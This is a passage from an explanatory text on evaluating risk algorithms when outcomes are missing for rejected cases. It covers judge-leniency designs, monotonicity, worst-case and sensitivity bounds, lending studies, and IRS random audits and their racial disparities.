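In the same worst case, the reduction in jailing falls from 42.0 to about 19 percent. More than half of the headline gain in court attendance remains under this very pessimistic assumption, mainly because much of it comes from jailing high-risk people whose outcomes are known. The worst case still relies on judge assignment, because it uses the outcomes of people whom lenient judges released to estimate outcomes for some of the people whom stricter judges jailed. All four rows also assume that judges would follow the algorithm every time.

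### From marginal applicants to all applicants

Economists use the same differences in leniency as an instrument. Dividing the difference in failure rates by the difference in approval rates gives

(0.189 − 0.044) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.36

The lenient officer made 400 more loans and had 145 more defaults. If the lenient officer would approve everyone whom the strict officer approves, then 36 percent of the *marginal* applicants, whose approval depends on the officer, would default. That is far above the strict officer's average default rate of 8.8 percent. The marginal rate is useful for deciding whether to lend more freely, but it leaves out the applicants whom both officers would refuse.

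The lender can try to fill this gap by extrapolation. The default rate is 8.8 percent when an officer approves half the applicants and 21 percent when an officer approves 90 percent of them. A straight line through these points reaches about 24 percent at full approval, close to the true 25 percent. Reweighting the strict officer's record gave only 13 percent.

Using the line means assuming that about 52 of the 100 people the lenient officer refused would have defaulted, when the true number is 61. Without the line, the lender would know only that the overall default rate lies between 18.9 percent, if none of those 100 would have defaulted, and 28.9 percent, if all of them would have.

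In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) explain the method by imagining a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. If courts assign cases at random, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants is close to the rate for all defendants. Where no such judge exists, the researcher fits a line or curve relating the other judges' misconduct rates to their release rates, then extends it to a release rate of 100%. The paper uses this approach to estimate racial disparities in an algorithm's recommendations.

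Extrapolation requires the pattern to continue beyond the judges in the data, though it doesn't require judges to agree on who is risky. Suppose again that the lenient officer refuses only future defaulters. That officer's default rate falls to 16.7 percent, and extending the line gives 18.6 percent instead of 25. A line always fits two points perfectly, so this lender would have no sign of the error. With dozens of judges, a researcher can at least see how scattered the points are and how far the line has to extend.

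### Judges who override an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses extrapolation to estimate whether judges improve on an algorithm when they overrule it. The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain, but could ignore both. They detained 12 percent of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released, and released 54 percent of those it would have detained.

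A judge may overrule the algorithm because they prefer to release more people in general, which is not evidence of skill. The study therefore compared the misconduct rate under each judge with the rate the algorithm would have had at the same release rate. Misconduct meant missing court or being arrested for a new offence. To estimate the algorithm's rate, the researchers needed the average risk of everyone scoring below a given cut-off, including those judges had jailed. For each cut-off, they plotted the judges' misconduct rates against their release rates among these defendants and extended a line to a release rate of 100%. Judges released most low-scoring defendants, so the line usually did not have to extend far.

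They estimated that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's, with a standard error of 0.5. The other 10 percent did better. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjustment for statistical noise, so luck alone does not explain the differences.

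The study also concluded that 69 percent of judges did worse than a random choice of whom to release. This estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points, and depends more on extrapolation. Released defendants had a misconduct rate of 15.9 percent, while the line gave an estimate of 14.7 percent for all defendants. Since judges released 83 percent of defendants, those they jailed would have had a rate of only about 9 percent, so judges would have been jailing safer people than they released. But the 14.7 percent estimate has a standard error of one point. If the true figure were 16.7 percent, the rate among jailed defendants would be about 21 percent.

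The comparison with the algorithm is more robust. In one check, the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off and considered the best and worst cases for everyone else. At least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. When the researchers ignored judge assignment and considered only the best and worst cases for all jailed defendants, the share could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent, so most of the information came from the natural experiment.

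Unrecorded information seems to have helped only some judges. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted judges' decisions from the facts available to the algorithm. The best judges did better than they would have by following the model's predictions, which suggests that they noticed something useful outside those facts. The rest did worse. Kleinberg and colleagues had found that New York's judges as a whole also did worse than a model of their decisions, and concluded that whatever made judges depart from their usual pattern was mostly noise.

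### Similar cases and no other influence

All these methods require lenient and strict decision makers to receive similar cases. In both cities, researchers compared cases from the same place and time and found that defendants' recorded characteristics were unrelated to which judge they got. This check cannot rule out differences in unrecorded characteristics, and neither city assigned judges by lottery, but rotating shifts make such differences unlikely. The methods would be much less reliable at a bank that sends doubtful applications to its most experienced officer, because that officer would look strict simply from receiving riskier applicants.

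The decision maker must also affect the outcome only through the decision. Loan officers break this requirement if they set different interest rates, and judges may break it by attaching different conditions to release. Angelova and colleagues found that their high-performing judges were much more likely to require drug treatment or mental health counselling, while the others relied more on money bail. They cite evidence that money bail does not change misconduct among those released. But if counselling does reduce misconduct, the high-performing judges may seem better at predicting misconduct partly because they prevent some of it. Their defendants' outcomes would then be a poor guide to what happens when an algorithm releases the same people without support.

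Measuring leniency is also a problem when there are many decision makers with few cases each. If an officer has handled ten applications, each approval adds ten points to that officer's approval rate. The measured leniency then partly reflects the decision it should explain, which brings back some of the original selection bias. In *Leniency Designs*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025) recommend calculating each officer's leniency from their other cases and comparing it only with that of colleagues who could have received the same case. They show that leaving out the case is not enough if the analyst then adjusts for many courts and dates, because the adjustment can bring that case's decision back into the leniency measure.

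### The dispute over monotonicity

The estimate of 36 percent for marginal applicants also depends on *monotonicity*, the assumption that a more lenient officer would approve everyone a stricter officer approves. This amounts to assuming that all officers rank applicants in the same order and differ only in their cutoff for approval.

Officers with different skills don't rank applicants in the same order. The officers in versions A and B both approve 400 strong files and 100 thin ones, but one has 80 defaults and the other 44. Under monotonicity, two officers with the same approval rate would make identical decisions on the same applicants, so their default rates could differ only by chance. Researchers use this implication as a test. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) developed a stricter version and applied it to data from a 2018 study by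 Stevenson. The test rejected the method's assumptions for robbery, drug selling and drug possession, which means at least one assumption is false, though not necessarily monotonicity.

In the mid-Atlantic city, too, judges with the same release rate had quite different rates of misconduct among the defendants they released, so Angelova and colleagues chose a method that does not need monotonicity. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) attributed about 40 percent of the variation in radiologists' pneumonia diagnosis rates to differences in skill.

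Most researchers now rely on a weaker condition called *average monotonicity*. For each applicant, the officers who would approve that person must be more lenient, on average, than the officers who would refuse. A strict officer can still approve someone a more lenient officer would refuse, as long as the condition holds on average.

Mungan (2026) argues in *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* that even this can fail under quite ordinary conditions. Suppose the evidence identifies future defaulters as reliably as future repayers, and officers have no strong *presumption*, meaning no decision they would clearly favour without evidence. An officer with no presumption at all then misjudges the same share of defaulters as of repayers. For example, a skilled officer might misjudge 10 percent of each group, and an unskilled officer 30 percent.

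| | Defaulters approved (of 250) | Repayers approved (of 750) | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled officer | 25 | 675 | 700 |
| Unskilled officer | 75 | 525 | 600 |

The skilled officer approves more people, and so counts as more "lenient", only because most applicants are good risks and this officer recognises more of them. Future defaulters have a lower chance of approval with this officer, which violates average monotonicity. The instrument calculation puts the default rate of marginal applicants at (25 − 75) / (700 − 600), or minus 50 percent.

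A negative default rate is an obvious warning, but the error is harder to spot when the question is how a decision changes later behaviour, as in Mungan's own example. Three judges decide whether defendants were negligent, and 60 percent of the defendants were. Being found liable raises a careful person's chance of future negligence from 10 to 20 percent and has no effect on negligent people. The best judge finds 95 percent of the negligent defendants and 5 percent of the careful ones liable, while the worst finds 55 and 45 percent liable. The best judge therefore finds more people liable overall but fewer of the careful people whom liability harms. Comparing the judges suggests that being found liable lowers the chance of future negligence by 20 percentage points, making a harmful decision seem beneficial.

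How much this matters depends on why decision makers differ. Mungan shows that average monotonicity is more likely to hold if most of the variation comes from different presumptions rather than different skill. The lender's strict and lenient officers satisfy the condition, at least on average within each type of applicant. The lenient officer approves a larger share of both future defaulters (76 percent, compared with 18 percent for the strict officer) and future repayers (95 percent, compared with 61 percent).

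Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues reply that violations of monotonicity cause little bias if they are rare or if the people affected resemble everyone else. The loan example supports this. Suppose the lender compares the lenient officer with version A's officer, who is stricter and cannot tell good risks from bad within a type of file. If the two officers choose independently within each type, the lenient officer would approve 432 people whom the stricter one would refuse, and 29 percent of them would default. The stricter officer would approve 32 people whom the lenient one would refuse, which violates monotonicity. Even so, the estimated default rate is 27 percent, only slightly below the correct 29 percent.

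They also propose testing for impossible results, such as the default rate of minus 50 percent. The test is easy to run, but they expect it to detect only gross violations, and the estimate of 27 percent would pass.

Direct evidence comes from courts where several judges vote on the same case, so researchers can see who disagrees with whom. Sigstad (2026) found that judges on such panels often violate strict monotonicity, but not severely enough to cause large bias. Mungan notes that 4 to 11 percent of the cases may also have violated average monotonicity, and that the conclusion that the bias is not large depends on hypothetical differences in the effects of the decisions. These were also criminal cases, where the presumption of innocence is strong, so violations are less likely than in many other settings.

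For bail and lending, the panel evidence makes me less worried about monotonicity than Mungan's theorem alone would, but it doesn't settle whether monotonicity holds, because the skill differences in the mid-Atlantic city were large. Researchers could survey decision makers, as Mungan suggests. A lender could ask its officers what share of applicants they expect to default, and how many good applicants they would refuse to avoid one default. The answers would show whether the officers have strong presumptions and how much those presumptions differ.

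## What can be concluded without knowing how selection worked?

The lender in version B got a good estimate by comparing two officers only because a lottery had divided the applicants between them. Many lenders have no such lottery and don't know how well their officers spot future defaulters, but they can still use their records to rule out some answers.

Of version B's 1,000 applicants, 500 received loans and 44 of those defaulted. As the two towns with identical records showed, the overall default rate could be as low as 4.4 percent, if every refused applicant would have repaid, or as high as 54.4 percent, if every one of them would have defaulted. These worst-case bounds need no assumption about how the officer chose. For applicants with recorded facts x, let π(x) be the approval probability and m(x) the default rate among those approved. Then

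lowest possible rate = π(x) m(x)

highest possible rate = π(x) m(x) + 1 − π(x)

The distance between the two is 1 − π(x), the share of applicants whom the officer refused.

The range of possible defaults is narrower for the new rule, which approves all strong files and no thin ones. The officer had already lent to 400 of the 500 applicants the rule approves, and 24 of those 400 defaulted. Anywhere from 0 to 100 of the other 100 could default, so the total is between 24 and 124.

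| | Known defaults | Unknown outcomes | Possible default rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 applicants | 44 | 500 | 4.4% to 54.4% | 25% |
| New rule's 500 loans | 24 | 100 | 4.8% to 24.8% | 10% |
| Officer's 500 loans | 44 | 0 | 8.8% | 8.8% |

All the uncertainty about the new rule comes from its ambiguous set, the 100 people it approves but the officer refused. The 400 thin-file applicants whom both would refuse don't affect its default rate. The officer's default rate of 8.8 percent falls within the rule's possible range, so the lender can't tell which is better, but switching would result in somewhere between 20 fewer defaults and 80 more.

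Bounds can also be computed for questions about two potential outcomes, such as what share of patients would recover with a drug but not without it. *Bounding Counterfactuals under Selection Bias* (Zaffalon, Antonucci and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that does this when selection has removed part of the data. In its example of 700 patients, this share is between 0 and 1.5 percent when the records are complete. The upper bound rises quickly as records are removed, and reaches 96 percent when none are left.

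### Subtracting before bounding

Some measures also count refusals. Suppose the lender wants to count its correct decisions, which are loans to people who repay and refusals of people who would default. Let u be the number of people who would default if given a loan among the 100 refused applicants with strong files, and w the number among the 400 refused applicants with thin files.

Officer's right decisions = 456 + u + w

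New rule's right decisions = 496 − u + w

Difference = 40 − 2u

If the lender bounds each total separately, the officer has between 456 and 956 right decisions and the rule has between 396 and 896. The rule's total minus the officer's could then be anywhere from −560 to +440. But w is the same unknown number in both totals, so subtracting one from the other before bounding cancels it and leaves a range from −160 to +40, a fifth as wide.

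Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) turned this cancellation into a general method in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*. The method helps most when much is uncertain about the cases that both policies refuse. It does not improve estimates of the default rate among borrowers, because that calculation never included those cases.

### Adding a restriction

The worst-case range includes some very unlikely possibilities. At one extreme, every refused applicant would have defaulted, although only 6 percent of approved applicants with strong files did. At the other, every applicant the officer turned away after an interview would have repaid.

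Suppose the lender assumes that refused applicants would default at least as often as approved ones with the same type of file, but at most 30 percentage points more often. The default rate among refused strong files then lies between 6 and 36 percent, or 6 to 36 people. Among refused thin files it lies between 20 and 50 percent, or 80 to 200 people. Adding the 44 known defaults gives 130 to 280 in total, so the overall default rate is between 13 and 28 percent. The lower limit equals the reweighting estimate. The new rule's default rate is between 6 and 12 percent, so the lender still can't tell whether the rule does better than the officer.

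Why 30 points and not 10? The lender can avoid choosing by asking how large the gap would have to be to overturn a conclusion. This value is the *breakdown point*. The record makes the new rule look better than the officer, and that impression survives as long as the rule's 500 loans lead to fewer than 44 defaults:

24 + 100 × (0.06 + gap) = 44

The breakdown point is a gap of 14 percentage points. If refused applicants with strong files would default more than 14 points more often than approved ones, the rule is worse than the officer. The true gap is 20 points, so the rule is worse, but the lender doesn't know that. The lender can, however, restate the breakdown point as the share of future defaulters the officer catches. At the breakdown point, 44 of the strong-file applicants would default, including 20 the officer turned away, so the rule is worse if the interviews catch more than 45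 percent of future defaulters with strong files.

### One framework for many assumptions

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, describe all such assumptions as limits on one quantity. Let δ(x) be the default rate of refused applicants with facts x minus that of approved applicants with the same facts. The default rate of everyone with those facts is then

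m(x) + (1 − π(x)) × δ(x)

Everything here except δ(x) can be estimated from the record. Setting δ(x) to zero assumes selection on recorded information, while allowing it any possible value gives the worst-case bounds. Rambachan and colleagues provide estimators for ranges between these two extremes, both for predicted risks and for common measures of accuracy. Their estimators use flexible machine-learning models with corrections like those in the doubly robust estimator.

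The table applies several restrictions to version B.

| Assumption about refused applicants | All applicants | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| They default as often as approved ones with the same file | 13% | 6% |
| They default 0 to 30 points more often | 13% to 28% | 6% to 12% |
| They default one to three times as often | 13% to 30.2% | 6% to 8.4% |
| None, but a lottery also sent applicants to a more lenient officer | 18.9% to 28.9% | 8.4% to 12.4% |
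| None | 4.4% to 54.4% | 4.8% to 24.8% |
| Truth | 25% | 10% |

The second and third rows show how much the form of the restriction matters. They give similar ranges for all applicants, but a limit of 30 points leaves open whether the rule beats the officer. A limit of three times puts the rule's default rate at 8.4 percent or less, so the lender would wrongly conclude that the rule beats the officer. This limit is too low for strong files, because refused ones default 4.3 times as often as approved ones (26 percent against 6). When approved files default at 6 percent, the limit allows refused files only 12 extra points.

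An instrument provides bounds without requiring anyone to choose a number. The lottery gave both officers similar applicants, so the true default rate of strong files must lie within the worst-case bounds from each officer's record. The strict officer's record gives 4.8 to 24.8 percent. The lenient officer approved 480 of 500 strong files and saw 42 defaults, which gives 8.4 to 12.4 percent. The second range lies inside the first, so it is also the range for the two records combined.

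Proxy outcomes can also be used to set bounds. Suppose a credit bureau knows which of the lender's applicants defaulted on a credit card. Among approved applicants with thin files, card and loan outcomes match for 80 percent. If the lender assumes the same rate of agreement among refused applicants with thin files, and 40 percent of those defaulted on a card, then between 20 and 60 percent would have defaulted on the loan. The rate is 20 percent if everyone whose outcomes differ defaulted only on the card, and 60 percent if they all would have defaulted only on the loan. These bounds are more cautious than treating card defaults as loan defaults, but they still depend on the proxy being equally reliable in both groups.

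### Limiting the odds of approval

Statisticians often restrict the past decision instead of the outcome. The *marginal sensitivity model*, which Tan introduced in 2006, limits how far knowing a person's potential outcome could shift their odds of approval beyond what the recorded facts imply. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p). For a chosen number Λ of at least 1, the model requires

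1 / Λ ≤ (odds of approval given x and the potential outcome) / (odds of approval given x) ≤ Λ

Applicants with strong files have an 80 percent chance of approval, or odds of 4 to 1. If Λ = 2, those who would default must have approval odds between 2 to 1 and 8 to 1, or a 67 to 89 percent chance. The officer actually approved 24 of the 50 future defaulters, or 48 percent, so Λ would have to be at least 4.3. This matches the earlier 4.3 because, by Bayes' rule, if future defaulters have a quarter of the usual odds of approval, they are four times as common among the refused as among the approved. The new rule's breakdown point on this scale is 3.3.

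*A General Approach to Relaxing Unconfoundedness* (2025) generalises the model so that the lower and upper limits need not be symmetric. This suits lending, where an officer who interviews applicants is probably less likely to approve those who would later default.

Rambachan and colleagues prefer to restrict outcomes. They consider it hard to reason about how unrecorded facts influenced past choices, especially when a decision had several stages, as when a bank offers a loan and the applicant turns it down. Their framework can convert limits on the odds of approval into limits on δ(x), so researchers can use whichever scale they understand better.

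### Loan applications at an Australian bank

Rambachan and colleagues tried their method on 372,346 applications for personal loans at Commonwealth Bank of Australia from July 2017 to July 2019. The median loan was 10,000 Australian dollars. About a third of the applications led to a loan, and 2.0 percent of those loans defaulted within five months. An application could fail because the bank refused it or the applicant declined the terms, perhaps after getting a better offer, unknown to the bank, from a competitor.

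They compared an ordinary score, trained on funded loans, with a cautious one that assumed unfunded applicants might be up to twice as likely to default as funded ones with the same recorded facts. The cautious score is the upper limit of each applicant's risk:

m(x) × (1 + (1 − π(x)))

It raises the estimated risk most for the kinds of applicants the bank seldom funds. In the loan example, the estimate would rise from 6 to 7.2 percent for strong files and from 20 to 36 percent for thin files.

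Switching from the ordinary score to the cautious one changed many applicants' rankings. Of those in the fifth decile of the ordinary score, 18.7 percent moved into the three safest or three riskiest deciles. If the bank funded only the safest third of applications, the choice of score would reverse the decision for 10.1 percent of all applicants. Those decisions would therefore depend on an assumption that cannot be tested with the data. The comparison doesn't show that the cautious score is more accurate, because nobody knows whether the unfunded applicants would have defaulted.

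The study also tested a simple benchmark score. The score's average squared error was 0.143 if selection depended only on recorded information, and between 0.138 and 0.182 if unfunded applicants were up to twice as likely to default as comparable funded ones. Under the first assumption, the error was larger for applicants with below-median incomes (0.169) than for those above the median (0.136). This gap remains as long as unfunded applicants are less than 1.69 times as likely to default as comparable funded ones. Beyond that breakdown point, the ranges for the two groups overlap and there may be no gap.

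Whether 1.69 is reassuring depends on how much the bank and its applicants knew that was not on file. The choice of measure also matters. The two income groups barely differed in AUC, which measures how well the score ranked people: it was 0.616 in the lower-income group and 0.603 in the higher-income one. The squared errors are also surprisingly large, since if 2 percent of people default, predicting 2 percent for everyone gives an error of only about 0.02. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* derives bounds for the wider trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

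### The worst predictions

An average can hide a small number of very bad predictions, and those may be concentrated among the people whose outcomes are missing. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, derived bounds for the average error in the worst 5 or 10 percent of predictions, a measure called *conditional value-at-risk*. The restriction is a limit Γ on how much the odds of default can differ between refused and approved applicants with the same recorded facts. For an approved default rate of m, the refused rate must lie between

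m / (m + Γ(1 − m)) and Γm / (1 − m + Γm)

If half of the approved applicants default and Γ is 2, between a third and two thirds of the refused ones would.

Mansouri applied this to 390,644 applications that Lending Club received in 2012. The lender issued 53,367 loans with a known final outcome, and 8,644 of them defaulted. The table gives the average squared error in the worst 5 percent of predictions for three models. Gradient boosting combines many small decision trees, and logistic regression is a standard linear method.

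| Model | Borrowers only | All applicants, Γ = 1 | Γ = 2 | Γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.795 | 0.733 | 0.703 to 0.759 | 0.682 to 0.773 |
| Logistic regression | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.770 to 0.831 | 0.745 to 0.843 |
| Logistic regression, defaults count double | 0.661 | 0.813 | 0.782 to 0.833 | 0.757 to 0.841 |

The last model looks best on borrowers but worst on all applicants. This reversal already appears at Γ = 1, so it comes from the different mix of applicants, not from unrecorded information. Gradient boosting remains the best of the three models at Γ = 2, but at Γ = 3 its range overlaps theirs.

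These ranges depend on an extrapolation that may be wrong. Lending Club required a credit score of at least 660, and none of the 180,903 applications below it, 46 percent of the total, led to a loan. Mansouri had to extrapolate their default risk from the borrowers. The odds limit allows for some error in that extrapolation, but if the error is large, the true value can lie outside the range.

Squared error can also be misleading. A model that predicts a 50 percent chance of default for everyone is useless for choosing borrowers, but its squared error is 0.25 in every case. Its error therefore has no uncertainty, and it beats all three models on their worst predictions.

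Mansouri also tested the method on borrowers whose outcomes were known, hiding about 55 percent of those outcomes in 20 different ways. Each time, the odds of default were three times as high among the hidden cases as among comparable visible ones. With Γ correctly set to 3, the ranges contained the true value in only 11 to 14 of the 20 trials, depending on the model and the share of predictions examined. Adding a margin for sampling error raised this to 19 or 20. Without that margin, no range contained the true value when Γ was below 2.

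### Are the ranges too wide to act on?

The most common complaint about bounds is that they seldom settle anything, and Mansouri's test partly supports it. For the worst 10 percent of predictions, bounds using the correct value of Γ settled none of the 60 comparisons between models. For the worst 5 percent, they settled 37 of 60, all correctly. Assuming that selection depended only on recorded information settled all 120 comparisons, because it ignored the uncertainty that the bounds include, but 16 of the answers were wrong.

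Even when the range of possible performance is wide for each of two policies, the range for the difference between them can show which is better. Guerdan and colleagues demonstrated this with about 48,000 records of patients whom doctors had considered for a programme for people with serious health needs. They compared the decisions of the doctors, who saw a risk score and talked to the patients, with enrolment by predicted cost alone. They used the marginal sensitivity model to bound the difference in the share of excluded patients who were rightly excluded. These bounds showed that enrolment by predicted cost alone would do worse in every group except white patients under 65. Bounding each policy separately gave a clear answer only for patients aged 65 and over. The data were a synthetic copy that preserved the averages and correlations of the real records, so the result illustrates the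 method and doesn't settle the medical question.

A lender still has to choose between the officer and the new rule, even if the range leaves open which is better. Manski argues that decision theory allows reasonable choices from interval predictions. Under the restriction of 0 to 30 points, the new rule would lead to between 30 and 60 defaults, compared with the officer's 44, so switching could prevent up to 14 defaults or cause up to 16 more. A lender that wants to minimize its largest possible mistake would narrowly prefer to stay with the officer. For individual applicants, Rambachan and colleagues derive the rule that does best in the worst case. It compares a weighted average of the lowest and highest possible risk with a cut-off, using weights based on the costs of each kind of error.

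Bounds can also show which missing outcomes would be most useful to find out. In Mansouri's test, revealing 16 percent of the hidden outcomes at random removed 16 percent of the uncertainty at a fixed error threshold, while choosing cases where the default risk was least certain and where default and repayment would lead to the most different errors removed 61 percent. This works when someone can look up an existing outcome, such as one in another hospital's records. A lender can't look up whether a refused loan would have been repaid, so it would have to grant some of those loans, ideally in a randomised trial.

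### Who chooses the number?

The second complaint, that the ranges depend on a number nobody can justify, is harder to answer. Version B's lender would have adopted a worse rule if it had chosen "up to three times as often".

Γ is the largest factor by which the odds of default are allowed to differ between approved applicants and similar refused ones. One way to choose it is to ask people who know the applicants, and Mansouri gives a formula for converting their answers into a value of Γ. If 10 percent of approved applicants default and an expert believes the rate among similar refused applicants is between 5 and 20 percent, Γ must be at least 2.25.

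Researchers also compare the unrecorded information with recorded facts by leaving out one recorded fact at a time and measuring how much the estimated odds of the decision change. In the loan example, applicants have even odds of approval if the lender ignores their files, and odds of 4 to 1 if it knows their file is strong. The benchmark is therefore 4, above the breakdown point of 3.3. This means an interview as influential as the credit file could make the new rule worse than the officer, and the interview in this example did.

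*Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (2026) applies this method to medical data with 47 recorded facts. Only 8 or 9 of them, depending on how the researchers calculated the bounds, had a benchmark below the breakdown point, so one missing fact as influential as most of the recorded ones could have overturned the conclusion. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) proposes similar comparisons for missing outcomes, with separate benchmarks for a fact's influence on selection and on the outcome.

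But the unrecorded facts may not resemble the recorded ones. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) stresses that benchmarks alone put no limit on the actual hidden factor, and *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) warns against using them to rule out confounding. Unrecorded facts might have less influence than recorded ones, because institutions usually record what they consider important. However, an interview is meant to find out what the file leaves out, so what it reveals may well have more influence.

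An instrument can support stronger conclusions, because some values of the sensitivity parameter, Λ, will contradict the data. *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* (Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) gives an invented example in which a random offer raises the share of people who take a treatment from 30 to 70 percent. With Λ = 1.6, the ordinary model puts the treatment's effect on the chance of success between −4.7 and +32.1 percentage points. Using the offer as an instrument narrows this to between 13.1 and 29.3 points, a range that is 56 percent shorter and excludes zero. The data in this example rule out values of Λ below 1.375, and the range stays above zero until Λ reaches 3.2.

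The lender with two officers can do the same. The lenient officer's record shows that between 42 and 62 of every 500 applicants with strong files would default. The strict officer approved 24 of those who would default, so between 18 and 38 of the 100 applicants that officer refused would default. Their default rate is 3 to 6.3 times the rate among approved applicants with strong files. Ignoring sampling error, the lender can reject every ratio below 3, including the ratio of 1 that would hold if the interviews gave the officer no useful information. The new rule is better only if the ratio is between 3 and the breakdown point of 3.3, which is a small part of the remaining range.

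Without an instrument, the breakdown point is easier to defend than a chosen limit because it leaves the judgement to the reader. It can still be misused. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accept that this has happened with the E-value, a popular measure in medicine of how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away a result. But they also point out that, of 69 comparison papers that didn't report an E-value, 52 did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all. Those papers in effect set the influence of hidden factors to zero, without justifying that number either.

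## What do randomised experiments settle?

Version B's lender has to work with wide ranges because nobody lent to the 500 refused applicants. It can narrow them by lending to some of those people at random. Suppose it draws 50 of the 500 by lottery. About 21 of the 50 will default, because 206 of the 500 would. Each lottery borrower represents ten refused applicants, so the estimated number of defaults if everyone got a loan is

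44 + 10 × 20.6 = 250

or 25 percent of all applicants, which is the true rate. Luck matters, since one lottery might produce 17 defaults and another 25. Half of all applicants were refused and 41.2 percent of those would default, so

standard error = 0.5 × √(0.412 × 0.588 / 50) ≈ 0.035

The lender would therefore usually get an answer between 18 and 32 percent, compared with worst-case bounds of 4.4 to 54.4 percent.

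This is inverse-probability weighting again, but the lender now sets the probability itself, at one in ten. Overlap and selection on recorded information hold by design among the refused applicants, whatever the officer noticed in the interviews. The lottery even measures how good those interviews were. By Bayes' rule,

P(approved | would default) = P(default | approved) × P(approved) / P(would default) = 0.088 × 0.5 / 0.25 ≈ 0.18

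so the officer approved 18 percent of future defaulters. The same calculation gives 61 percent of future repayers.

The lender would need more than 50 lottery loans to choose between the officer and the new rule. Their decisions differ for the 100 refused applicants with strong files, who would get only about 10 of those loans. If the lender reserved all 50 for this group, it could expect 13 defaults, a rate of 26 percent with a standard error of 6 points. The new rule is better than the officer only if the group's default rate is below 20 percent, which is just one standard error lower, so the result would still leave some doubt. Cutting the standard error to 3 points would take about 210 loans to such applicants, but this branch has refused only 100 of them.

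Random lending also leads to more defaults, which cost the lender money and harm the borrower. The first lottery produces about 21 defaults, whereas 50 of the officer's usual loans produce about 4. A few lenders have lent at random anyway, but courts cannot jail people by lottery, and few would randomly release defendants whom judges consider dangerous.

### Random tax audits

A tax authority learns whether a return is correct only by auditing it. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) received about 148 million individual returns for 2014 and chose 780,627 of them for ordinary audits, mostly using rules and risk scores. It also audits about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year, with known selection probabilities that vary between groups of taxpayers. Examiners check nearly every line of these returns. The agency uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train one of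 the main models that select returns for ordinary audits. It doesn't train that model on the results of ordinary audits.

In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), Henderson, Chugg and colleagues worked with the IRS to study what is lost through this randomness. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a complete population in which every error was known. Each selection method they tested could pick 600 returns a year and received the results a year later.

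| How the method picks returns | Unpaid tax found | Audits that found under $200 | Bias in estimated average underpayment | Spread of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7m | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Largest predicted underpayment | $43.6m | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Largest predicted, with a tenth at random | $41.3m | 38.3% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| At random, with better odds for riskier returns | $41.5m | 37.6% | 0.4% | 31.0% |

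Auditing the returns with the largest predicted underpayments found more than three times as much money as auditing at random, and fewer honest taxpayers were audited. But when a model was trained on those audits, its estimate of the average underpayment across all returns was off by 16 percent. The method in the last row gives every return a known chance of an audit and weights the results accordingly. It finds nearly as much money without the bias, but its estimates vary twice as much from one run to the next as those from random audits. An agency that must publish a reliable yearly figure might reasonably accept a little less revenue for a steadier estimate.

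Random audits can also test an algorithm that nobody has used. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although its selection process does not use race. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers inferred it from names and neighbourhoods. The gap was concentrated among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for workers on low and middle incomes.

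Black claimants may have been audited more because they underpaid more. Ordinary audits cannot test this because they show underpayment only on the returns the IRS chose. Elzayn and colleagues used random audits to estimate how common each level of underpayment was in each group, then made the same Bayes calculation as the lender. At every level of underpayment, Black claimants were more likely to be audited.

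They then applied several selection rules to the claimants among 71,878 randomly audited returns, always auditing the same share as the IRS does. Two of the rules are impossible in practice because they use the true errors, but they show what would happen if predictions were perfect.

| Audits go to the returns with the largest | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underpayment per audited return |
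|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| True overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| True total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

The actual audit rates were 3.00 and 1.04 percent, close to the first row. That fits the stated aim of the IRS's main programme in this area, to find people who claimed credits they weren't entitled to. Such errors often concern which children a taxpayer may claim, and they were more common on Black taxpayers' returns. The largest total underpayments came mostly from people who hid business income, who were disproportionately not Black. Much of the gap therefore came from the agency's choice of what its algorithm should detect. Better predictions of the same target would have narrowed the gap but not removed it.

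Switching targets would raise the agency's costs. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants, and the share of audits involving substantial business income would rise from 3 to 93 percent. Elzayn and colleagues calculate that the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost.

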